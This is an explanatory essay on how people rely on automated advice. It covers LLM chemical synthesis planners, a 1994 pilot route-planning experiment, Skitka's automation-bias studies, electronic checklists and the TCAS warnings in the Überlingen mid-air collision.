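*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, ranks the types of evidence for a synthesis planner from weakest to strongest: reproducing known reactions, checks that the structures are chemically valid, expert opinion, new experiments, and experiments that another laboratory has repeated. Most of the figures for language models come from the weaker types. For example, the review cites a 2026 study in which a model agreed with independent chemists on 71% of judgements about strategy.

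The levels can give very different results. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) reports that 97.4% of its model's answers were chemically valid, but that they scored only 74.4% for synthesis feasibility. A molecule can be drawn correctly even though the proposed reaction would not produce it.

None of these works gives a general rate at which proposed routes succeed in the laboratory, and that rate would depend heavily on the length of the route. If each step independently had a 90% chance of working, a three-step route would succeed 73% of the time and a ten-step route only 35%. SynthEx's routes average about ten steps. Chemists can often rescue a failed step by changing the conditions, so a fair test would also have to specify how many attempts they get.

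Hand-written systems often fail because a rule is missing. Chematica found no route to the antibiotic CJ-16,264 because nobody had yet given it a rule for one type of reaction. When a program returns nothing, the user at least knows that it has failed. A missing rule can be harder to notice when the program still returns a plan. In a plan for another natural product, Chematica added a temporary chemical group to control a reaction that probably didn't need one, and the extra work looked like part of a sound plan. For taxol, a complex cancer drug, the program probably had the necessary rules but ran out of memory before it could find a route.

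Language models more often have the opposite problem. They can propose a step for almost any molecule, including steps that look reasonable but don't work. SynthEx's reviewing stage judged about 27% of the steps in a route infeasible in the first drafts, and about 6% after six rounds of repair. But the same language model wrote, reviewed and repaired the routes, so it could have missed the same mistake at each stage. Armstrong and colleagues have not tested the routes in the laboratory, and their specialists found occasional errors in them.

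Human chemists also propose plausible steps that fail. Jieping Zhu's group tried to make melonine, a plant compound, with a ring-closing reaction modelled on the way the plant probably makes it. It failed because atoms in the chain linking the two reacting parts collided with a neighbouring ring, which kept the molecule from folding into the necessary shape. SynthEx's route uses the same ring closure but with a different link, which should avoid the collision. Zhu, a co-author of the SynthEx paper, thinks this version is more likely to work and intends to test it. Such a collision is hard to foresee from a flat drawing of the molecule, so even an expert's approval can't replace the experiment.

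### What a laboratory test catches, and what it costs

A chemist can soon check a synthesis plan by measuring the product of a reaction and comparing it with what the plan predicted. In the 2020 tests, the researchers compared their final products with published measurements or with a purchased sample. If a step fails, the chemist usually loses time and materials but can return to an earlier stage or try another route. A doctor who gives a patient the wrong antibiotic can't so easily undo the delay in treatment.

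A chemist can't rely on testing a route to find dangerous reactions or products, because the experiment could injure her. She has to check for them before starting. Testing also can't reveal a good route that the program never proposed. If she assumes that no route exists because the program found none, she makes an omission error, and with no route to test, she won't see a reaction fail and discover the mistake.

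Testing is also slow compared with planning. Chematica produced most of the 2018 routes in under 20 minutes each, while the company allowed up to 70 hours of bench work to test one. Armstrong and colleagues have released 3,243 SynthEx routes. At 70 hours each, testing them all would take one full-time chemist more than 130 years, and many would take longer because the molecules are so complex. A failure at the ninth step wastes the work on the previous eight, so a chemist can save time by first testing the riskiest reaction on a simpler molecule.

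Good explanations can make this choice easier. For each reaction, Chematica gives suggested conditions and a reference to similar published chemistry, so the user can look for weak points before buying anything. SynthEx gives its reasoning in words, which may help in the same way, but a fluent explanation of a wrong step could also persuade a chemist to spend a month on it.

A literature search found no study that compared chemists planning with and without such a tool. The nearest evidence was *AiZynth impact on medicinal chemistry practice at AstraZeneca* (2024), which presents seven cases in which the software helped the company's chemists over three years of use. The cases range from confirming early drug candidates to improving later production routes, so the tool seems to have been useful for several kinds of work. But we can't tell from seven selected successes how often its advice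 wasted a chemist's time, or how often the chemist would have found the same route without it.

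## A flight-planning aid that sometimes suggested a bad route

An airline pilot with thunderstorms ahead has to choose a way round them before anyone knows exactly where they will be, and can't test the route first, whereas a chemist whose planned reaction fails can try another. Pilots often make such route changes with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, the ground staff who plan its flights. A dispatcher shares legal responsibility for each flight with the captain, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*.

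A computer can search the many possible routes round a large storm much faster than a person can. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether the way a computer offers routes affects which one the pilot chooses, including when it suggests a poor one.

### Three versions of the same program

The researchers recruited 30 pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and randomly assigned ten to each version of a planning program:

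- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another. The program then worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the program did all this and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, based on limits of no turbulence and no rain.

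Every pilot had the same weather maps, which showed current conditions and a forecast for one hour ahead. After about an hour and a half of training, they all worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

The program's one important weakness was that it treated the forecast as certain. Suppose a route runs between two storms, each with an independent one-in-five chance of spreading into its path. The chance that the gap stays open is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, but a program that ignores forecast error counts the route as clear. It will even rank this route above one with light turbulence, because the turbulence breaks a limit and the risk of the gap closing does not.

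This is a typical source of brittleness, since no set of rules covers everything that matters on a flight. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same pilots, gives an example. Over the continental United States, 33,000 feet is an altitude for eastbound flights only, but a controller may let a westbound flight use it if there is no eastbound traffic. Designers usually deal with such gaps by leaving the final decision to a person, who is supposed to notice when the program's advice doesn't fit the situation.

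### Four storms

The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten made the choice that the program suggested by default.

| Case | Program's suggestion | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | A route passing close to the north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
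| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, all 30 pilots went north. Most of those with a computer-generated route accepted it, while six of the ten sketchers stayed further from the storm in case it moved. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable, so the difference doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. The sketchers were more cautious, but two of them left the original route later than they should have and used more fuel.

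The computer's help was clearly useful in Case 2. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the headwinds there were strong. Four sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind map. Only three of the ten pilots in the request group opened it, but nine of the ten still went the right way because the program had suggested it. Checking so little would not protect them when the program was wrong.

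In Case 3, the program wrongly proposed the more dangerous of two routes when the limits were set to no turbulence and no rain. Storms were scattered across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. With those limits, the program proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are very changeable, and the two could have grown together. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the program proposed a western route instead, which the researchers considered clearly better.

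Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the request group and one sketcher. Another sketcher avoided that route but went all the way round the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

Case 4 had no clear right answer. Going north of an isolated storm near Dallas saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra security of a southern route was worth the extra time and fuel. Layton and colleagues concluded that even a program that makes good suggestions should let pilots build their own plans, because experienced people can reasonably weigh the same risk differently.

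### How the suggestion changed the search

Pilots who receive a finished route might stop looking for others. The researchers counted how many pilots worked out routes in more than one direction, such as both north and south of a storm.

| Case | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Early advice seemed to narrow the search in the first two cases. In Case 3, though, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored more than one direction, so they were not just accepting whatever appeared on the screen. Four of the ten still ended up with the poor route.

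Their comments suggest that the advice affected how they judged the alternatives. Several sketched or requested the western route, then rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They went back to the computer's eastern route because they had no other candidate. They had looked hard for faults in the western route but had not asked what would happen to the eastern one if the storms moved. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

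Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, and they used Case 1 to show what it leaves out. A sketcher had to build his route one leg at a time. At a waypoint labelled DPR, he had to zoom in on the map to decide whether to turn towards the destination or continue further north. He could then see that turning would take the plane close to the storm's forecast position, which prompted him to wonder whether the forecast was right. One sketcher said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

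Most pilots with a computer-generated route never had to make that decision. They looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and checked the fuel and arrival time. They therefore skipped the step at which a pilot would normally have started to doubt the forecast. If this account is right, a display that brings pilots back to that step would help more than telling them to be more sceptical.

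The researchers also missed this. Before the experiment, they predicted that pilots with automatic suggestions might think less about forecast error, but they did not realise that this would matter in Case 1.

Working leg by leg can also mislead. At each waypoint, the one sketcher who chose the poor eastern route in Case 3 picked the leg that looked best in the part of the map he was viewing. He never compared the whole eastern route with a western one, and he too said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. Some pilots made the simpler mistake of planning the first part of the flight with the forecast map instead of the current one.

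### How much weight ten pilots can bear

The Case 3 result is the experiment's best-known finding, but statistically it is one of the weaker ones. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which means four pilots instead of one. Eight of the 30 pilots chose the poor route, and one of the eight was a sketcher. If the design had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the sketchers would occur about 15% of the time (a one-sided Fisher test, comparing sketchers with the other two groups). Case 3 was also the only case in which the program's advice was poor, and that was the researchers' judgement, since nobody flew the route.

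The stronger evidence is in Case 1, where 18 of 20 pilots took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who sketched. This result and the pilots' comments make the explanation for Case 3 plausible, but they don't show how often automatic advice would lead pilots into real trouble.

It is also hard to say which version an airline should have bought. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 reroutings resemble Case 3 and the rest resemble Case 2, and that pilots behave as they did in the experiment. Automatic suggestions would lead to eight poor routes, while sketching would lead to only two but make 392 flights about eight minutes longer. An airline that looked only at average fuel use and flight time would prefer the automatic version, and might not notice the six extra flights routed between severe storms unless something went wrong on one of them.

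### The dispatchers

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes the team's identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers are important to test because they plan routes all day and would be likely to use such a program.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then reported on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots using the three designs. These are evidently the same people as in the two earlier experiments, so the paper is better read as a joint analysis than as a third experiment. They concluded that a suggestion made early in someone's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect both how they assess the situation and how they judge the alternatives. Keeping a person in charge is therefore a less dependable safeguard than it sounds,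 because the program's advice can influence the judgement that person needs to catch its mistakes.

### A similar test thirty years later

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied the related decision of where to land when a flight can't reach its destination. They put 32 professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet that showed a table of the surrounding airports, their weather and runways, and the fuel that would remain on arrival. They divided the pilots into four groups of eight. One group had only this table. A second group also got up to three recommended airports when an emergency occurred. A third got no recommendations, but the table highlighted possible problems in yellow or red throughout the flight. The fourth had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

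In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But the other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too, and the system did not consider traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table.

| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic, out of 8 |
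|---|---|
| Table only | 1 |
| Recommendations | 6 |
| Highlights | 4 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 |

The difference between the first two groups would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so this is better evidence than Case 3 that a poor recommendation can lead experienced pilots to choose badly. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

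Highlighting alone misled some pilots. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots without highlights dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. But many of those who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe. One said this was why he had looked at Hanover. A program can therefore bias a decision by making a minor problem look serious, even if it recommends nothing.

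*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) cites this experiment as showing that continuous hints lead to less overreliance than recommendations. The differences are in that direction, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Even the larger difference, between six pilots with recommendations alone and three with both kinds of support, would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

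Recommendations also saved less time than one might expect. In a second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, but a sensible explanation is that pilots who had been using the table during normal flight often had an airport in mind already, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Those who first saw the system's evaluation in the emergency had to check its answer from scratch. The advice made almost no difference to which airport pilots chose, since seven of the eight without any advice chose Casablanca, as did all 24 others.

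### Showing more than one route

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm. The pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might notice that one depended heavily on the forecast. They also proposed a warning for any route that passed too close to a developing storm, or a more cautious program that would not suggest such routes. They expected these changes to help but warned that pilots might focus on the displayed routes and overlook a better one.

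Commercial software is moving in this direction. Skywise (2026) describes a new release of its flight-planning tool that calculates several complete routes at once, lets dispatchers compare them by fuel, distance and other measures, and uses colours to show which comply with the rules. Such a comparison would have helped in Case 2 by making the southern route's extra fuel and time obvious. In Case 3, it would also have needed to show how each route would be affected if the storms moved 20 miles, because otherwise the eastern route could still have looked acceptable.

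Another option is to let people start before the computer does. Zhang and Reicherts describe a study of investment decisions that compared two language-model tools. One recommended funds directly, while the other asked users to explain their own plan and then commented on it, much as a critiquing system does. People using the second tool built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, but participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred, partly because the direct recommendations gave them more new ideas. Zhang and Reicherts think the best time for advice may be when someone has a rough plan but is still weighing it up. Earlier advice can anchor the person's thinking, and later advice may come after they have decided.

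*LeRAAT* (2025) describes an experimental cockpit assistant that uses a language model and ranks airports by runway length, weather and distance when it detects a problem such as a fuel leak. Three professional pilots tried it in a simulator and particularly liked its advice on where to divert. Their approval is weak evidence that it would improve decisions. The pilots in the 1994 experiment also liked their program, and one said it would be hard to get people off it. Yet more than a quarter of the group chose the bad route in Case 3.

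Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were much more selective with Flyways, a program that alerts them to possible route improvements. They accepted 32% of its suggestions in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, according to Aerospace America. As with the doctors' overrides at LDS Hospital, the figure alone doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes. An airline could find out by recording the reason for each refusal and checking both routes against the conditions that later developed.

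## A cockpit monitoring aid and the errors of people who relied on it

In the flight-planning experiment, pilots could not be sure how the storms would move, so the bad route was bad only in the researchers' judgement. In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested people on a simpler task, in which every event had a correct response and the instruments were never wrong. Anyone who followed bad advice had the right answer on the same screen. Skitka describes the experiment and a follow-up in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

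### Eighty students and a hundred events

The 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events in all. If the student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

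Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. It was right on 88 events. On six it displayed nothing, and on the other six it gave a false instruction, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

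Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while unaided students missed only 0.18 of the same six. Commission errors were even more common, with aided students following an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions. Only one aided student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aided students scored higher overall, with 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. The table shows where the points came from. The last two rows of events are calculated from the averages above and the totals.

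| Events | Aided students | Unaided students |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 that the aid failed to flag | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 with a false instruction | 2.1 (35%) | 6.0 (100%) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The unaided students never saw the false instructions, and their total implies they got full marks on those six events. Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the unflagged events, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%. The 65% is probably a mistake, since it matches the share of false instructions those students followed.

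### When the aid stops paying

The aid prevented about 11 errors per student on the events it got right and caused about six on the others. Students' accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher with the aid when it was right and about 52 points lower when it was wrong. One wrong event therefore cancelled the benefit of about four right ones, and the two groups would have made the same total number of errors if the aid had been wrong one time in five.

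The same answer comes from writing each group's score in terms of *w*, the share of events on which the aid is wrong:

aided score = 94.4(1 − *w*) + 47.0*w*

unaided score = 81.6(1 − *w*) + 98.6*w*

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.20. In the experiment *w* was 0.12, so the aid helped on balance. But each group had only about 40 students, so the gain on ordinary events could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 18 points, and the two would then be equal at a *w* between about 0.13 and 0.25.

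The calculation assumes that people would rely on a worse aid as much as on this one. They would probably notice the extra mistakes and check more often, which would reduce the harm. Conversely, if an aid failed only once in 10,000 events, people might stop checking altogether and miss nearly every failure.

It also assumes an equal mix of the two kinds of failure. False instructions did more damage, so an aid whose only failures were false instructions would stop being a net benefit when it was wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 25% for an aid that failed only by displaying nothing.

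The researchers also scored the two kinds of event differently. They counted any response to the six unflagged events as a success, even the wrong button, because it showed that the student had noticed something, but counted only the correct response to ordinary events. This probably explains why unaided students scored 97% on the unflagged events and 82% on the ordinary ones, although they had no prompt for either. If about one response in six was wrong in both groups, as those two figures suggest, stricter scoring would move the break-even point only slightly, to about 21%.

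A more serious limitation is that the total weights all errors equally. If each error the aid caused did more than 1.8 times as much harm as each one it prevented, the students would have been better off without it, even at 12%. A designer therefore has to consider which errors an aid prevents and causes, as well as how many.

The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it had flagged about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, but both figures were 94%. Together, their estimates imply that the aid failed on roughly a third of events, well past the break-even point. They relied on it anyway, so telling people an aid's true error rate may not be enough to make them check it.

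### Why people stop looking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both kinds of error by the way people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly, so it makes sense to look less often at one that an aid covers. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person learns that looking less is safe, looks even less often, and isn't checking when the aid fails.

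On this account, the problem should be worst when people are doing several tasks at once, and it should affect experts as well as beginners. Experience with an aid that usually works could even make the problem worse.

Inattention easily explains omission errors, but commission errors need a little more explanation, because a message about a gauge gives the person a reason to look at it. Some people may act on the message without looking at the gauge. Others may look and decide that the aid is more likely to be right, which was unreasonable in this experiment because they knew the gauges could not be wrong. Others may look at the gauge without taking in the reading. A designer who wants to prevent commission errors needs to know which of these is happening, since making the gauge easier to find would help only the people who don't look at it.

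The student experiment doesn't show where the aided students' spare attention went. If they had moved it from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better, but their tracking was not significantly better. They also reported trying just as hard as the unaided students. The joystick task may have been too insensitive to show a small change in attention.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives Skitka's explanations, several of which are social. People tend to put less effort into a task they share with others and to feel less responsible for it. They may treat a computer as one of those others, or defer to it as an authority. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" did make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (0 means no relationship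 and 1 a perfect one). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that caused it.

These explanations are compatible with the one based on attention, because a person who feels that the aid is responsible for watching the gauges has another reason not to look at them.

### A second person, a warning and a reminder

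Aircraft have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka's follow-up tested whether this works for mistakes that start with an aid. Its 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 single-person crews. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot used the joystick and buttons. The co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to imitate a real co-pilot's other work.

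Pairs did no better than students working alone. Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. A co-pilot with no other work might have caught more of these errors, but real co-pilots are busy too. Sharing the task may also have made each student less vigilant, which would offset some of the benefit of having a second person watching.

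The follow-up also compared three kinds of training.

| Training | False instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Students must check them | 3.31 |
| Students must check them, and learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the basic training, though they still followed 43% of the false instructions. They flew straight after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit would last. None of the training reduced omission errors. People can check a false instruction when it appears, but to catch an event that the aid fails to flag, they have to keep watching the gauges all the time.

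Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but this made no difference to either kind of error. Because the word appeared with good and bad instructions alike, it could not help students decide which ones to doubt. When the aid missed an event, it gave no instruction, so the word did not appear.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that encouraging the feeling would reduce errors.

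Aviation Today describes what seems to be the same experiment. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

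Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who did this could sincerely report having checked, so an airline that relied on pilots' own accounts would underestimate how often they follow false warnings.

### Electronic checklists

Pilots use checklists to confirm routine steps, such as setting the flaps for take-off, and to work through emergencies. With a paper list, they can skip a line or lose their place after an interruption. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes how the Boeing 777's electronic version prevents many of these errors. The electronic checklist highlights the next unfinished item, keeps the crew's place and uses sensors to confirm that many switches are in the right position.

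In Detroit in 1987, a crew distracted while taxiing skipped the checklist that included the flaps and went on to the next one. The take-off warning also failed to sound. The aircraft crashed, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. The 777's system would have displayed the skipped checklist first and marked the flaps as incomplete until they were set.

Two Boeing employees examined 81 accidents between 1978 and 2001 to estimate how many such a system could have prevented. For each accident, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two and added up the results. An accident with probabilities of 50% and 80%, for example, counted as 0.4 of an accident prevented.

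| Type of electronic checklist | Estimated accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Without links to the aircraft's sensors and warnings | 8.3 |
| With those links, as on the 777 | 15.2 |
| With an added alert for an unfinished take-off or landing checklist | 19.5 |

Boorman acknowledges that the analysts were not impartial and that nobody had tested their probabilities experimentally. The method also counts only accidents that the system might have prevented, not those it might cause. Still, the case for using the system on routine steps is strong, because a sensor can detect whether the flaps are set and the checklist can keep the item open until they are.

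In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared how crews using paper and electronic checklists diagnosed an engine problem in a NASA simulation. They concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on it, instead of the instruments, to judge the aircraft's condition. Working from memory had a similar effect. According to Aviation Today, 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those whose checklist sensed completed steps automatically. The magazine presents the shutdown as an error.

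These percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA simulation with twelve crews and three checklist designs: paper, an electronic list on which the crew acknowledged each item, and an electronic list that marked items complete by itself. If this was the same simulation and the crews were divided equally, the percentages represent one crew out of four and three out of four. A difference at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

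The Boeing and NASA findings are compatible. Linking the checklist to the aircraft's sensors and warnings nearly doubled the estimated number of accidents prevented. Some of these links catch slips, such as selecting the wrong switch, in steps the crew already intended to take. Others use the aircraft's fault messages to select an emergency checklist, so if a message is false, the crew may complete every step of the wrong procedure. An airline could reasonably let the system confirm switch positions while still requiring pilots to read the engine instruments before shutting down an engine.

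### Misses and false alarms

Designers can often make a warning system more sensitive, so that it misses fewer problems but gives more false alarms. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) linked false alarms to people acting on fewer alerts, and missed problems to people relying less on the system when it gave no alert.

False alarms are often more noticeable than misses, however, which might have explained the difference. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) therefore made the two equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount, but the effects on behaviour still differed. People acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses,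 and relied on the absence of an alert more often when it was prone to false alarms.

A single trust rating would not have revealed this difference. The break-even calculation also can't be applied unchanged to an aid with a different mix of errors, because people adjust to the kind of mistake they see. Someone who has had many false alarms may follow fewer bad instructions but also ignore a correct alert.

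## Collision warnings in the air: when pilots should obey the machine

In Skitka's experiment, students could check the aid's instructions against gauges that were never wrong. An airline pilot on a collision course at night has no such reliable check. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns the crew about the other aircraft and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The United States required it on larger passenger aircraft by the end of 1993, after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Europe began requiring it in 2000. Unlike the crews who got a false fire warning, pilots who get a TCAS instruction nearly always do best to obey it immediately.

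### From a radio reply to an instruction

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with the aircraft's code and altitude. TCAS sends its own signals, which the transponders of nearby aircraft also answer. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay in the reply and measures its direction with a special antenna. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

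Every second, TCAS estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

In its booklet on the system, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, credits John Morrell of the Bendix company with the idea of using time instead of distance. An example is the 2002 collision near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs it from the aircraft's own data. The two aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, or nautical miles per hour. Dividing 9.94 by 710 gives 0.014 hours, or 50 seconds. Fourteen seconds later they were 7.11 miles apart, with 36 seconds left. At a closing speed of 100 knots, the same 7.11 miles would have taken more than four minutes.

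At cruising height, TCAS gives a traffic alert ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The alert helps pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they should not change course because of it. At about 35 seconds, TCAS gives an instruction (a "resolution advisory"), such as "climb, climb". It does so only if the aircraft are converging in height as well as horizontally, so one that will cross far overhead does not trigger an instruction. According to FAA slides, the instructions aim for a vertical gap of at least 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude.

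If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots should react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose a crew has 30 seconds left once it reaches that speed. It will climb or descend 750 feet in that time, so the result depends on what the other crew does:

| The other crew | Vertical gap when they cross |
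|---|---|
| Obeys its own instruction | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Goes the same way at the same speed | 0 feet |

Ignoring an instruction therefore halves the gap, while doing the opposite removes it.

### The collision at Überlingen

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the controller did not have its visual warning of conflicts, and the main telephone lines were off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times. He was busy at the next desk with a delayed Airbus.

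The captain of the Tupolev was supervising another pilot, who was flying. A copilot with no official duties on this flight sat behind them.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews heard "traffic, traffic". |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down. At the same moment TCAS told his crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. |
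| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down." |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to descend. |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot pointed this out too. |
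| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller and TCAS gave the captain opposite instructions, and he had already acted on the controller's. The BFU thinks the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller's urgent tone and his mention of other traffic suggested that he had seen the problem and solved it. His repeated instruction then cut short the crew's discussion.

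Either his plan or the TCAS plan could have worked. The Tupolev descended more than 1,000 feet before the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed well above. Under the TCAS plan, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below the Tupolev even if the Tupolev had stayed level instead of climbing. They collided because the Tupolev followed his plan while the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended.

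This was under-reliance, because the captain overrode correct machine advice. To judge that advice, he needed to know what the Boeing's crew would do, as well as whether descending was a sensible way to avoid the Boeing. TCAS had just told that crew to descend. The BFU suggests that he may not have known that the system normally gives the two crews complementary instructions.

TCAS could have reversed its instructions and told the Boeing to climb, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically. They were descending at nearly the same height, with a gap smaller than that. The designers had set the limit to prevent frequent reversals, which would have damaged pilots' trust. The rule was brittle because it also blocked a reversal that the crews badly needed.

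### Rules that pointed both ways

The captain could have found support for his decision in several official documents. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said that nothing in them should stop pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's flight manual said that the most important means of avoiding collisions were keeping a visual lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS described it as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first.

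Other passages favoured obeying TCAS. The same flight manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, and the manufacturer's guide told pilots not to delay their response. An ICAO annex also warned against opposite manoeuvres, but the BFU thought the warning was poorly placed because the annex consisted mainly of technical specifications. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but their exercises did not include a controller giving the opposite instruction.

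The rules for controllers also had a gap. A controller was supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported following TCAS, but this depended on the controller hearing the report. The Boeing's crew could not report until 23 seconds after their TCAS instruction, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

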